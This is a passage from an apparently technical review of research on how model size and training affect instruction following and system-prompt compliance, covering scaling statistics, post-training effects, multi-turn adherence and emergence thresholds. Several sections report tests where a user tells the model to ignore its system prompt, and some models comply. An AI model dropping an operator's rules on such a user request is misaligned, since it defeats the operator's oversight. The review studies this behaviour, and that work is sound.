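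With data on enough models, researchers can use statistical methods to try to separate the effects of size and training. Sun and Wang (2025) did this for two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The first dataset covered 1,186 models, and the second covered 4,569 models on six benchmarks, including IFEval. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. On the harder benchmarks, gains became unpredictable above about 84 billion parameters, and scores declined on three of them, including IFEval.

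An earlier paper on the first dataset, *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), sets out the main method, a generalized additive mixed model. For model $i$ with score $y_i$, it has the form

$$\log y_i = f(\log N_i) + b_{a(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $f$ is a curve fitted to the data, $b_{a(i)}$ is an adjustment for the model's architecture, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the variation that the other two terms don't explain. The "additive" part is the curve, which can bend, unlike a straight line. The "mixed" part is the adjustment, which the method treats as a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. An architecture with few models therefore gets an adjustment close to zero unless its scores are very unusual.

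To stop $f$ from chasing noise, the fitting procedure penalizes sharp bends. In its usual form, it minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(\log y_i - f(\log N_i) - b_{a(i)}\big)^2 + \lambda \int f''(x)^2\,dx$$

where a larger $\lambda$ forces a smoother curve. (The full method also penalizes large adjustments.) A sudden step in the data would come out as a ramp, especially at sizes with few models. The method is good at finding broad trends but is poorly suited to proving that no step exists.

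Adjusting for architecture also accounts for only part of how a model was made. In the first dataset, 54% of the models had the Llama architecture, which developers other than Meta have used with their own data and post-training. Two models with this architecture get the same adjustment no matter how differently their developers trained them.

Sun and Wang also found significant differences between pretrained and post-trained models, but none among models that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. This doesn't establish that the three methods are equally good, because only 1.8% of models in the first dataset, about 21, had gone through reinforcement learning, and that dataset did not include IFEval.

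The first dataset contains slight evidence of a threshold. Sun and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, don't increase until about 1.3 billion parameters, as one would expect if the smallest models were guessing. Yet they conclude that the abilities don't appear suddenly, on the grounds that none of the curves starts with a flat stretch.

### What an average over recipes can hide

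Averaging over recipes can hide abrupt changes in the same way as averaging over wordings. If four model families switched from no compliance to full compliance at 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 billion parameters, the shared curve $f$ would still rise gradually. In general, if every recipe has its own threshold $N^*$, the average at size $N$ is

$$\bar r(N) = P(N^* \le N)$$

This curve shows how much the thresholds vary across recipes, but not how steep the change is within any one recipe.

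The adjustment for architecture moves a family's whole curve up or down, so it doesn't solve this problem. If families have different thresholds, their curves need to move left or right, as in $f(\log N - h_a)$, where $h_a$ is the shift for each family. Sun and Wang's result is therefore good evidence that no single size threshold applies to all models, but weak evidence about whether compliance jumps within a family. The Qwen3.5 and Qwen2.5 results in the previous section test that better, although each covers only five or six sizes.

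There is also less independent evidence than the number of models suggests, because many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models. In the first dataset, 63% of the models were fine-tuned. If the 4,569 models came in groups of 45 with a common base, and scores within a group had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 200 independent models by the design effect formula.

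The decline at the largest sizes, which begins above 80 billion parameters, has even less support. In the first dataset, only 24 models (about 2%) had between 35 and 80 billion parameters. The largest had 180 billion, but the published size groups stop at 80 billion. If the second dataset had a similar mix, only about 90 of its models would have between 35 and 80 billion.

With so few models, one or two with weak training recipes can make the curve decline at the end. The five models in the table with 67 to 72 billion parameters average 0.78 on IFEval. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* lists two larger ones, Qwen1.5 110B and the 104-billion-parameter Command R+, which scored 0.59 and 0.75, an average of 0.67. A curve through these seven models would decline above 72 billion parameters. But Qwen1.5 110B was trained on only 3 trillion tokens, and five months later the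 same developer released a smaller model that scored 0.86 after training on six times as many. Weaker training could also explain the decline that Sun and Wang found, since developers had trained few very large open models with the latest recipes.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

Another approach is to estimate how well a model can do with a good training recipe, rather than averaging over good and bad ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does this with about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. It estimates the 98th-percentile score of post-trained models at each level of pretraining compute, instead of the highest score, because outliers were common.

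With $z$ as the base-10 logarithm of compute, their curve is

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bz)}}$$

The fitted curve starts at a floor $y_0$, rises in an S-shape and levels off at $y_0 + L$. The constant $b$ sets the steepness of the rise, and $a$ sets its position. The fitting procedure penalizes the curve 49 times as much for lying below a model's score as for lying above it by the same amount, so about 2% of the models end up above the curve.

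For IFEval, the curve reaches 0.83 at $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. A developer could use that much compute to train 11 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens or 83 billion parameters on 2 trillion, so the curve doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data. The training recipe can also matter a lot when compute is about equal. Llama 3.1 8B took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train and scored 0.79, close to the estimated limit, while DeepSeek 67B took about $8 \times 10^{23}$ and scored 0.56.

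More compute adds much less than that at the top of the range. Llama 3.1 70B took almost nine times as much compute as the 8B version and scored eight points higher.

This approach also shows a jump more clearly than an average does. With the four imaginary families, the upper limit would jump from zero to 100% between 1 and 2 billion parameters, because the best family switches there and the others don't lower the limit. A gradual rise in the limit would be evidence against the idea that every recipe has an abrupt threshold leading to full compliance. In the table, scores near the limit rise gradually, from 0.74 for Gemma 2 9B at $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 70B at $6 \times 10^{24}$. Any jump would have to come at lower compute, since Gemma 2 9B already meets most of the instructions.

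To check the S-shape, the researchers fitted several kinds of curve to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. If a curve fits well, 98% of the new models should fall on or below it. Across the six benchmarks, the actual share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the S-curve, 3.6 for a flat line and 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve. The more flexible curve did no better than the S-curve, so the results gave no sign of a jump that an S-curve would miss. But an S-curve can itself be very steep, and the result for IFEval could differ from the average.

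The limit on IFEval was fairly stable over time, though models released between July and September 2024 exceeded the curve fitted to earlier models more often than intended, which suggests that training recipes were still improving. The researchers then tested about 2,400 models outside the leaderboard, with release dates up to March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best results stayed within the limits set by the leaderboard curves, with the main exceptions in mathematics.

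So compute seems to set a limit on IFEval scores, and the recipe seems to determine how close a model gets to it. Later recipes seem to have raised that limit only a little, but the limit can change more for other abilities. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the estimated limit for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 0.03 at the start of the researchers' combined dataset to 0.94 at the end.

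These tests don't show that anyone could have forecast the scores of larger models. The researchers tested later models only within the range of compute that the earlier ones covered, so a jump beyond that range would not have counted as an error.

### Instruction following and general ability

Post-training raises IFEval scores much more than it raises scores on knowledge tests. *Prescriptive Scaling* also tested developers' original pretrained models. These were already close to the limit for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on IFEval. More compute also made pretrained models worse in some cases, whereas the limit for post-trained models rose consistently. Plotting IFEval scores against model size could therefore produce a very different curve for pretrained models than for post-trained ones.

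If instruction following were just one more result of general ability, a model's other scores would predict its IFEval score. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, describes a way to test this with methods from human psychology. The score $U_{mp}$ of model $m$ on benchmark $p$ follows

$$\log\frac{U_{mp}}{1-U_{mp}} = \mu_p + \lambda_p\theta_m + \omega_{mp}$$

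where $\theta_m$ is the model's general ability, $\mu_p$ is how easy the benchmark is, and $\lambda_p$ is how strongly it depends on general ability. The remainder $\omega_{mp}$ covers whatever is specific to that model on that benchmark. If instruction following is partly separate, the remainders for IFEval should be large and should vary with how developers trained their models.

The ten models in the table fit that description. Their scores on MMLU-Pro and BBH have a correlation of 0.92, so either test largely predicts the other. IFEval's correlation is only 0.52 with MMLU-Pro and 0.60 with BBH. The link to size differs as well:

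| Correlation with the logarithm of | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| IFEval | −0.12 | 0.96 |

In the clearest example, the larger Qwen1.5 110B led Llama 3.1 8B by 10 points on MMLU-Pro and 11 on BBH but trailed it by 20 on IFEval. The correlations between the three tests are only illustrative, because nine of the ten models come from the top of a ranking by user preference. A sample that also included weak models would probably show stronger correlations between all three.

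*Prescriptive Scaling* found similar evidence in a much larger sample. It reduced the six benchmarks to independent patterns of variation, three of which accounted for about 95% of the differences between models. Only the first rose clearly with compute. Models therefore differ in ways that more compute doesn't reliably change, although this result alone doesn't show that instruction following is one of them.

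The evidence doesn't show that each developer has a fixed strength in instruction following. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared developers' relative strengths across categories such as coding, creative writing and instruction following. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were relatively strong at following instructions, while Google's and Meta's were relatively strong at creative writing and long conversations. But shuffling the developers within each category barely changed the average similarity between their profiles, from −0.048 to −0.051. Training recipes can still matter a great deal without producing lasting differences between developers, because developers copy one another and change their methods with each release.

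### The same models before and after post-training

The cleanest way to isolate training is to compare a pretrained model with its own post-trained version, since both have the same size and pretraining. Sorensen and colleagues did this for Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (14 billion). They tested in-context steerability in their wide sense, using task descriptions and examples such as one person's earlier survey answers. They tried three prompt formats on the post-trained models and kept the best result, to avoid putting those models at a disadvantage.

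Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Most of the others showed no significant change. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. But on eight ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

The damage was greater than accuracy suggests. For tasks with free-text answers, the post-trained models gave lower probability to the right text in 117 of 144 comparisons and higher probability in 2. The results for predicting a person's answers in the World Values Survey show how the two kinds of score can diverge. The typical probabilities below come from converting the published average log-probabilities:

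| Model | Accuracy before → after post-training | Typical probability of the person's actual answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 22% → 1.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 18% → 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 21% → 17% |

Gemma and Qwen chose the right answer almost as often as before, but they now assigned very high confidence to their wrong answers. Llama changed much less. None of the three models changed size, so the difference between them must come from how their developers trained them.

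The same post-training made models far better at following a plain request. Sorensen and colleagues also tested models on 22 tasks, each with many valid answers that a program could check. Given only a description of what to produce, the pretrained models gave a valid answer less than 20% of the time, while the post-trained models did so more than 70% of the time.

These results are compatible, because a model's final preference depends on both its starting preference and how far the prompt moves it. For example, post-training might lower the log-odds of an unusual survey answer from −1 to −4 by making the model strongly favour another answer. If a few examples of a person's views raised the log-odds by 2, the pretrained model would end at 1 and choose the unusual answer, while the post-trained model would end at −2 and keep its default. A direct command to give the unusual answer might raise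 the post-trained model's log-odds by 10, enough for it to comply easily. Sorensen and colleagues similarly suggest that post-training creates strong expectations that examples can't override. They also suggest that developers may train too heavily on tasks with a single right answer or on particular benchmarks. They did not test these explanations against each other.

In tests of their own training method, the choice of data mattered even when model size and the amount of data were the same. They trained pretrained models on about 3,900 sequences, taken either from tasks that require steering or from ordinary tests of ability. Given only a description and 100 attempts, the models trained on steering tasks produced an average of 21.8 different valid answers, compared with 12.7 for those trained on ability tests. With the full set of 38,800 steering sequences, the average rose to 36.7.

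But people who judged replies to ordinary chat requests found that the Gemma model produced by this training often failed to meet precise requirements such as "in five words".

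## Do system prompts behave like other instructions?

Most of the evidence on model size concerns instructions that usually come from the user, such as "in five words". The FLAN, moral self-correction and Qwen3.5 studies all put the instruction in the task text or the user's message, as IFEval does. Developers need to know what happens when the instruction is in the system prompt instead.

For the earlier results to carry over, moving an instruction has to affect small and large models alike. Suppose that the log-odds of complying with an instruction in the user's message are $\alpha + \beta \log N$, as in the invented rule from the first section. If moving it to the system prompt adds $\pi + \kappa \log N$, then

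$$\log\frac{r_{\text{sys}}}{1-r_{\text{sys}}} = (\alpha+\pi) + (\beta+\kappa)\log N$$

When $\kappa$ is zero, the curve shifts toward larger or smaller models but stays just as steep. When $\kappa$ isn't zero, a curve that rises gently in one place could rise steeply, or even fall, in the other. There is no strong reason to expect $\kappa$ to be zero. Models learn how to treat a system prompt during post-training, and *IHEval* (2025) notes that developers rarely disclose what kinds of system prompts they trained on.

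Following a system prompt also involves more than following a single request. The model has to obey the system prompt when nothing contradicts it, keep obeying it over many turns, and rank it above a conflicting user request. A larger model could be better at one of these without being better at another.

### The same rules in two places

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) tested five models on blocks of 10 to 160 rules for writing a short essay. Every block included the same five rules, among them a word-count range and a required closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Eliav put the rules either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message with the system prompt left empty. Eliav also tried four text formats and ran 20 trials for every combination of model, number of rules, format and placement. A program checked whether each essay followed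 each rule.

This is the share of responses that followed every rule, over all formats and both placements:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
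| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

At 80 rules, only four of the 800 responses followed every rule. Eliav calls this a hard floor, but a score that counts only perfect responses would be near zero even if the model followed most of the rules. A model that independently follows each rule 95% of the time would give a perfect response to 80 rules 1.7% of the time, and to 160 rules about once in 3,700 attempts. On the same assumption, Sonnet 5's drop from 93.8% to 23.8% perfect responses means that the rate at which it follows each rule fell from 99.4% to 96.5%. Few developers write prompts this long. The real system prompts collected for *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* contained an average of 5.1 checkable rules.

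At 160 rules, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised average adherence, the share of individual rules followed, by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B. Sonnet 5 showed no detectable difference. The perfect-response rate is zero in both places, so it can't show whether placement matters at 160 rules.

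Average adherence is also an imperfect measure, because the mix of rules changes as the list grows. The five fixed rules are harder than the word rules, and they make up half of a list of 10 but only 3% of a list of 160. If a model followed 60% of the fixed rules and 95% of the word rules at every list length, its average would still rise from 78% with 10 rules to 94% with 160. This does not affect the placement comparison, because the rules are the same in both places.

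At 160 rules, each placement has 12,800 rule checks per model, but they come from only 80 responses, so the checks may not be independent. If checks within a response had a correlation of 0.05, the margin of error on the difference between placements would be about 3 to 4 points. Qwen 27B's difference of 1.8 points could then be due to chance, but Gemini's 8.7 points would be too large for chance to explain. Some of Gemini's responses to long lists of rules contained only a fragment of what looked like internal checking, with no essay. If this happened more often when the rules were in the user's message, it would account for part of Gemini's drop.

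Other comparisons give conflicting results about whether instructions work better in the system prompt or the user's message. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* moved IFEval's constraints into the system prompt and found that a model's ability to follow them in the user's message did not always transfer, though specific training could help. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tested models that produce speech. Moving the instruction to sound sad from the user's message to the system prompt reduced performance by about 30% for GPT-4o, 50% for GPT-4o mini and 20% for Step-Audio 2 mini.

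*SCOPE* (2025) found the opposite for an AI agent on a set of practical tasks. The agent succeeded on 46.1% of the tasks when its guidelines were in the system prompt and 41.2% when they were in the user's message. But these figures measure task success, not compliance. The researchers suspect that when the guidelines were in the user's message, the agent followed them too strictly and gave up early.

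### Label and position

Moving an instruction out of the system prompt changes the marker in front of it and often its position relative to the question. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated these two changes using Qwen3.5 27B and multiple-choice questions that the model reliably answered correctly. Ni added a note recommending a wrong answer, placing it at the end of the system prompt, at the top of the user's message, or after the answer options.

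Moving a bare note from the system prompt to the top of the user's message, which changes little except the label, raised the error rate by 3.4 points. Moving it from there to after the options raised the rate by another 7.8 points. When the note came with a false argument, the first move raised the error rate by 5.6 points and the second lowered it by 27.3. So a test that moves text from the system prompt to the end of the user's message may mostly measure the effect of position. Eliav's test is less affected by position because the rules came before the essay task in both cases. Ni's result concerns one model and advice about facts, and instructions might have different effects.

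Qin and colleagues took the system prompts from *SysBench*, relabeled the same text as a user's message, and measured how the model's attention to it changed. Attention is the weight that a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In three open models, the text's average share of attention changed by about 1% or less. The researchers concluded that models don't strictly distinguish the two kinds of message and that training data matters more. However, a model can give two texts equal attention and still follow one more reliably than the other.

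### Five turns under one system prompt

In 356 of the 500 *SysBench* conversations, the later requests depend on earlier ones, and in the other 144 every request stands alone. Combining the published results for both kinds gives the share of conversations in which the model had met every constraint so far:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 47.8% | 17.8% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
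| Qwen2 72B | 77.0% | 53.0% | 38.4% | 24.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% | 31.6% | 18.2% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.0% | 46.8% | 30.2% | 20.8% | 16.0% |

The larger Qwen2 model is 1.6 times as successful as the smaller one after one turn and 18 times as successful after five. A reader who saw only the five-turn results might conclude that models with 7 billion parameters can't stick to a system prompt.

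But most of that difference comes from requiring success on every turn, which widens the gap between two models even if neither forgets anything. When Qwen2 7B had made no mistakes so far, it succeeded on the next turn about 36% of the time, and this rate hardly changed from the second turn to the fourth. These figures show no sign that its compliance declined after the second turn, but they could hide some forgetting, because the conversations that go longest without a mistake probably have the easiest system prompts.

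Models of nearly the same size also differ in how well they keep following a system prompt as a conversation goes on. Qwen2 72B started 8 points ahead of Llama 3.1 70B but finished slightly behind. Its chance of getting through the next turn without a failure fell from 69% at the second turn to 59% at the fifth, while Llama's rose from 68% to 77%.

Some of the later failures follow from earlier ones, an effect that a single-turn test can't detect. When Qin and colleagues replaced a model's previous replies with correct ones, compliance improved, mainly in conversations whose turns depended on each other.

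### When the user asks for the opposite

Geng and colleagues built their conflicts between system prompt and user from 100 writing tasks and six pairs of opposite constraints, such as capitals or lowercase, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. Each constraint in a pair took a turn in the system prompt, for 1,200 test cases. The system prompt won only if the response met its constraint and not the user's. Averaged over several ways of writing the prompts, it won in these shares of cases:

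| Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 10.1% | 16.4% | 29.9% | 40.8% | 45.8% |

Size helped little. The larger Llama gained six points from almost nine times as many parameters, and GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini. Even the Llama gain depended on how the researchers wrote the system prompt. With the simpler set of instructions, the system prompt won this often:

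| Content of the system prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint only | 6.8% | 14.2% |
| Constraint and a copy of the task | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Constraint and an order to always follow it | 10.8% | 31.7% |

A researcher who used only the second version would have reported that the larger model is slightly worse, and one who used only the third would have reported a threefold improvement.

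Models can score this low while still following one of the two instructions. Geng and colleagues also calculated how often the models followed the system prompt, counting only responses that met exactly one of the two constraints. Each constraint was tested in both places, so a model unaffected by placement would score 50%. Qwen scored 14.4%, Claude 23.6% and GPT-4o mini 47.5%, so Qwen and Claude usually followed the user's instruction in these responses. This may be partly because the user's message comes last, although order mattered little when Geng and colleagues put both constraints in one user message.

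The same models could prioritise one instruction over another when the text included a familiar reason to do so. When both constraints were in the user's message and one was attributed to a large majority of experts, Qwen's score for that constraint was 65.8%. A follow-up study, *Who is In Charge?*, found that the model internally represents conflicts between system and user instructions but does not consistently prioritise the system instructions.

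### Model size with and without a conflict

*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, August 2026) tested 16 models that accept images. Each of 2,258 questions about a picture came with a constraint in the system prompt, such as one on format or persona. In a second version, the user told the model to ignore that constraint. GPT-5 mini scored each response's compliance from 0 to 1, and the study counted scores of at least 0.8 as compliant.

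The table sets their results beside the share of *SysBench* turns with every constraint met:

| Model family and sizes | No conflict | User conflicts with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2: 7B, 72B (*SysBench*) | 29.3%, 67.4% | 18.6%, 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B (*SysBench*) | 48.2%, 60.7% | 42.3%, 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL: 2B, 8B, 32B (images) | 34.8%, 55.1%, 60.9% | 19.1%, 17.3%, 8.4% |
| InternVL3.5: 1B, 8B, 38B (images) | 23.8%, 47.8%, 52.3% | 19.8%, 19.9%, 15.7% |
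| GPT-5.4: Nano, Mini, full (images) | 67.0%, 76.0%, 83.5% | 59.5%, 67.8%, 83.3% |

When there was no conflict, larger models complied more in every family, as they usually do with instructions in the user's message. Compliance also didn't jump in the families with three sizes. Qwen3-VL's log-odds rose by 0.8 from 2 to 8 billion parameters and by only 0.2 from 8 to 32 billion, although both steps are fourfold. That is a far slower rise than the 2 log-odds per doubling on RACE-Middle. But the image test averages over 22 kinds of constraint, so an abrupt change in any one of them could be missed, and the gaps between the three sizes are wide.

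When the system prompt conflicts with the user's instructions, the effect of model size depends on the model family. The largest Qwen3-VL model followed the system prompt less than half as often as the smallest, while the largest GPT-5.4 model followed it almost as often as it did without a conflict. Yeo and Kim suggest that the larger Qwen3-VL models are better at following the user, at the expense of the system prompt.

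Log-odds make this explanation easy to state. Let $s(N)$ be the pull of the system prompt's instruction and $u(N)$ the pull of the user's opposite one, and let $b$ be the log-odds with neither:

$$\Lambda_{\text{no conflict}} = b + s(N), \qquad \Lambda_{\text{conflict}} = b + s(N) - u(N)$$

If the pulls of the system prompt ($s$) and the user's request ($u$) both grow with model size but $u$ grows faster, larger models will follow the system prompt more often when the two don't conflict and less often when they do. A small model's 19% compliance would then not show that it prioritizes the system prompt, because it may have failed to act on the user's request to ignore it. Training a model to put the system prompt first would make $s$ grow faster. Geng and colleagues credit such training for the more orderly way that OpenAI's models handle the conflicts they detect.

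The text-only *SysBench* families don't show the decline, and Yeo and Kim attribute it to combining conflict with images. Their evidence is that five models kept their usual ranking in *SysBench*'s conflicts but not in the image test. The strongest of the five was Qwen3-VL 8B, so the comparison left out the 32-billion-parameter model in which compliance fell most. The two tests also use different kinds of conflict. *SysBench* includes requests outside the assistant's role, such as asking a calculator to translate, and refusing one of those differs from ignoring a direct order to drop a rule.

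How well larger models follow user messages is some evidence of whether they obey a system prompt that the user doesn't contradict, but we can't use it to predict what they do when the user objects. Better instruction following can then make a model more likely to obey the system prompt or less likely to, because the user's objection is also an instruction.

### The missing experiment

No known study measures compliance with system prompts on a continuous scale across different sizes of one model family, though several come close. Yeo and Kim's judge gave graded scores, but their published compliance rates use the 0.8 cut-off. Dong and colleagues measured steerability at three Qwen2.5 sizes, and separately amplified the system prompt's effect, but their index counts yes-or-no answers chosen by greedy decoding. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) used continuous measures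 of how much system prompts changed the internal activity and output of six Qwen2.5 sizes, but they did not measure whether the models complied.

The experiment would be cheap to run on a family with downloadable weights. At each size, researchers could score the same compliant and default responses twice, once with the instruction in the system prompt and once with it at the start of the user's message. The gap between the two log-odds is the effect of placement:

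$$\Lambda_{\text{sys}} - \Lambda_{\text{user}} = \pi + \kappa \log N$$

If the gap stayed the same across model sizes, the steepness measured with user messages would also hold for system prompts. Otherwise, researchers would have to measure the system-prompt curve separately.

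## Is there evidence of a real transition?

Without that experiment, the best evidence that models can change abruptly comes from other abilities, such as passing exams, adding long numbers and memorizing facts. These abilities differ from obeying a system prompt, but some reported jumps remain under a better score, so compliance might jump too.

Schaeffer and colleagues traced most of the jumps on one list to two pass-or-fail scores, which leaves a few unexplained. Berti and colleagues note that the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities describes sharp jumps on four tasks, including French-English translation, even when answers could receive partial credit.

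Partial credit can still bend a curve, though. BLEU, a common score for translations, rewards runs of one to four words that match a human translation. If a model gets a share $p$ of the words right and its errors are independent, a run of $n$ words matches with probability $p^n$. BLEU takes the geometric mean over the four lengths, so the score is roughly

$$p^{(1+2+3+4)/4} = p^{2.5}$$

A model that gets a fifth of the words right would score about 2%, and one that gets four-fifths right would score about 57%. On a graph, the weaker model would look almost unable to translate.

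### A threshold in pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* presents evidence that is harder for the artifact view to explain. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved copies during pretraining, tested them on 12 datasets with ordinary task prompts, and compared the scores with pretraining loss instead of model size.

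Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese), all three models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

For the two exams, the researchers also used two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. Both began to beat guessing at about the same loss. With four options, a model that gives each one a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

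$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

and lower is better. The models' Brier scores did fall before the threshold, but only from worse values toward 0.75. The models were losing confidence in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

So a continuous metric did not remove the threshold. But a threshold can be a bend in a curve instead of a jump. Du and colleagues themselves write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is low enough. With $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for its threshold, their formula for the score above guessing is

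$$\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $f$ starts from zero at the threshold, the curve changes direction there but has no gap. Suppose exam accuracy is 25% at any loss above 2.2 and rises by one point for every 0.01 that the loss falls below 2.2. Two models with losses of 2.25 and 1.95 would score 25% and 50%, which looks like a jump. Models with losses of 2.15 and 2.05 would score 30% and 40%, showing that the rise is gradual. If accuracy truly jumped at 2.2, two models on either side of it would differ by at least the size of the jump, however close their losses were.

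The distinction matters less for forecasting. A researcher who had only models with losses above 2.2 would have seen none of the three scores improve beyond guessing, and would have had nothing to extrapolate. This is a clear exception to the idea that abilities show up in continuous metrics before they show up in accuracy.

There was another way to forecast it, however. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed the threshold after enough training, while models with up to 6 billion parameters that had trained on no more than 500 billion tokens stayed close to guessing. The threshold therefore belongs to the loss and not to any particular size, and a small model trained for a long time can locate it. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ as

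$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$, $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The loss reaches $\eta$ at the size

$$N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A researcher who knew $\eta$ from the small model could calculate how large a model must be to cross the threshold with less text.

This works only for models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, because otherwise their losses aren't comparable. Loss also doesn't always determine ability. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

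A bend in the scaling curve is plausible for instruction following too. In Farajidizaji and Raina's tests of Qwen3.5 models, compliance on a reading test was flat between the two smallest models, then rose with model size.

### Training runs that succeed or fail

Training experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest another way a jump can be real. They taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with hints about each digit's position, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in random seed. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

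An answer counted only if every digit was right, so the researchers checked whether the scoring had created the groups. They replaced accuracy with a continuous error score, based on the token in each answer $x$ that the model found least likely:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i\, \ell(x_i)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test answers and $\ell(x_i)$ is the loss on token $i$. The two groups remained.

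As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of models with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those models. The one exception was a sudden change between two and three layers.

An invented example shows how misleading a single model per size can then be. Suppose that a successful training run gives a model that scores 90%, a failed one gives a model that scores 5%, and the chance of success rises by 20 points at each size:

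| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that training succeeds | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 13.5% | 30.5% | 47.5% | 64.5% | 81.5% |
| One possible set of single runs | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at each step. But with one run at each size, there is a 57% chance that every model fails up to some size and every larger model succeeds. This apparent threshold could be in any of the four gaps between sizes. There is also a 41% chance that some larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found a real case of this on a counting task, where average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Chance differences between runs could also explain some of the reversals between neighbouring models in released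 families.

In that case, neither side of the debate is quite right. The jump between two released models is real rather than a measurement artifact, because one model has the ability and the other lacks it. But it doesn't show the size at which the ability becomes available, since another training run at the smaller size might have succeeded. Researchers would need about 93 training runs at each size to distinguish a 30% chance of success from a 50% chance, based on the same formula used to calculate how many test prompts are needed to compare two models.

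Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum size. Models with a single layer never learned to handle longer sequences, however wide they were. Once models were large enough, a distinct group of successful runs appeared all at once, at a size well below the one where most runs succeeded. A curve drawn from single runs would therefore usually put the threshold too high.

To see whether larger models behave the same way, the researchers took two pretrained Qwen2.5 models and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They trained each model on a mixture of news and exam questions, repeating the process 80 times per mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups on MMLU. One group scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had not learned to answer in the required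 format. The other gave valid answers and scored at least 25%. The two groups also appeared in the log-probabilities. The 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixture all scored around 25% or higher.

In these experiments, the behavior closest to following an instruction is answering in the required format. But the researchers had deliberately damaged the models and retrained them on examples of that format. It is not known whether ordinary post-training also produces some models that obey system prompts and others that don't, depending on the seed.

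### Facts that compete for capacity

Luck doesn't explain every sharp rise. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the mixture. Each biography gave five facts, such as a birth city and an employer. They tested the models by having them complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

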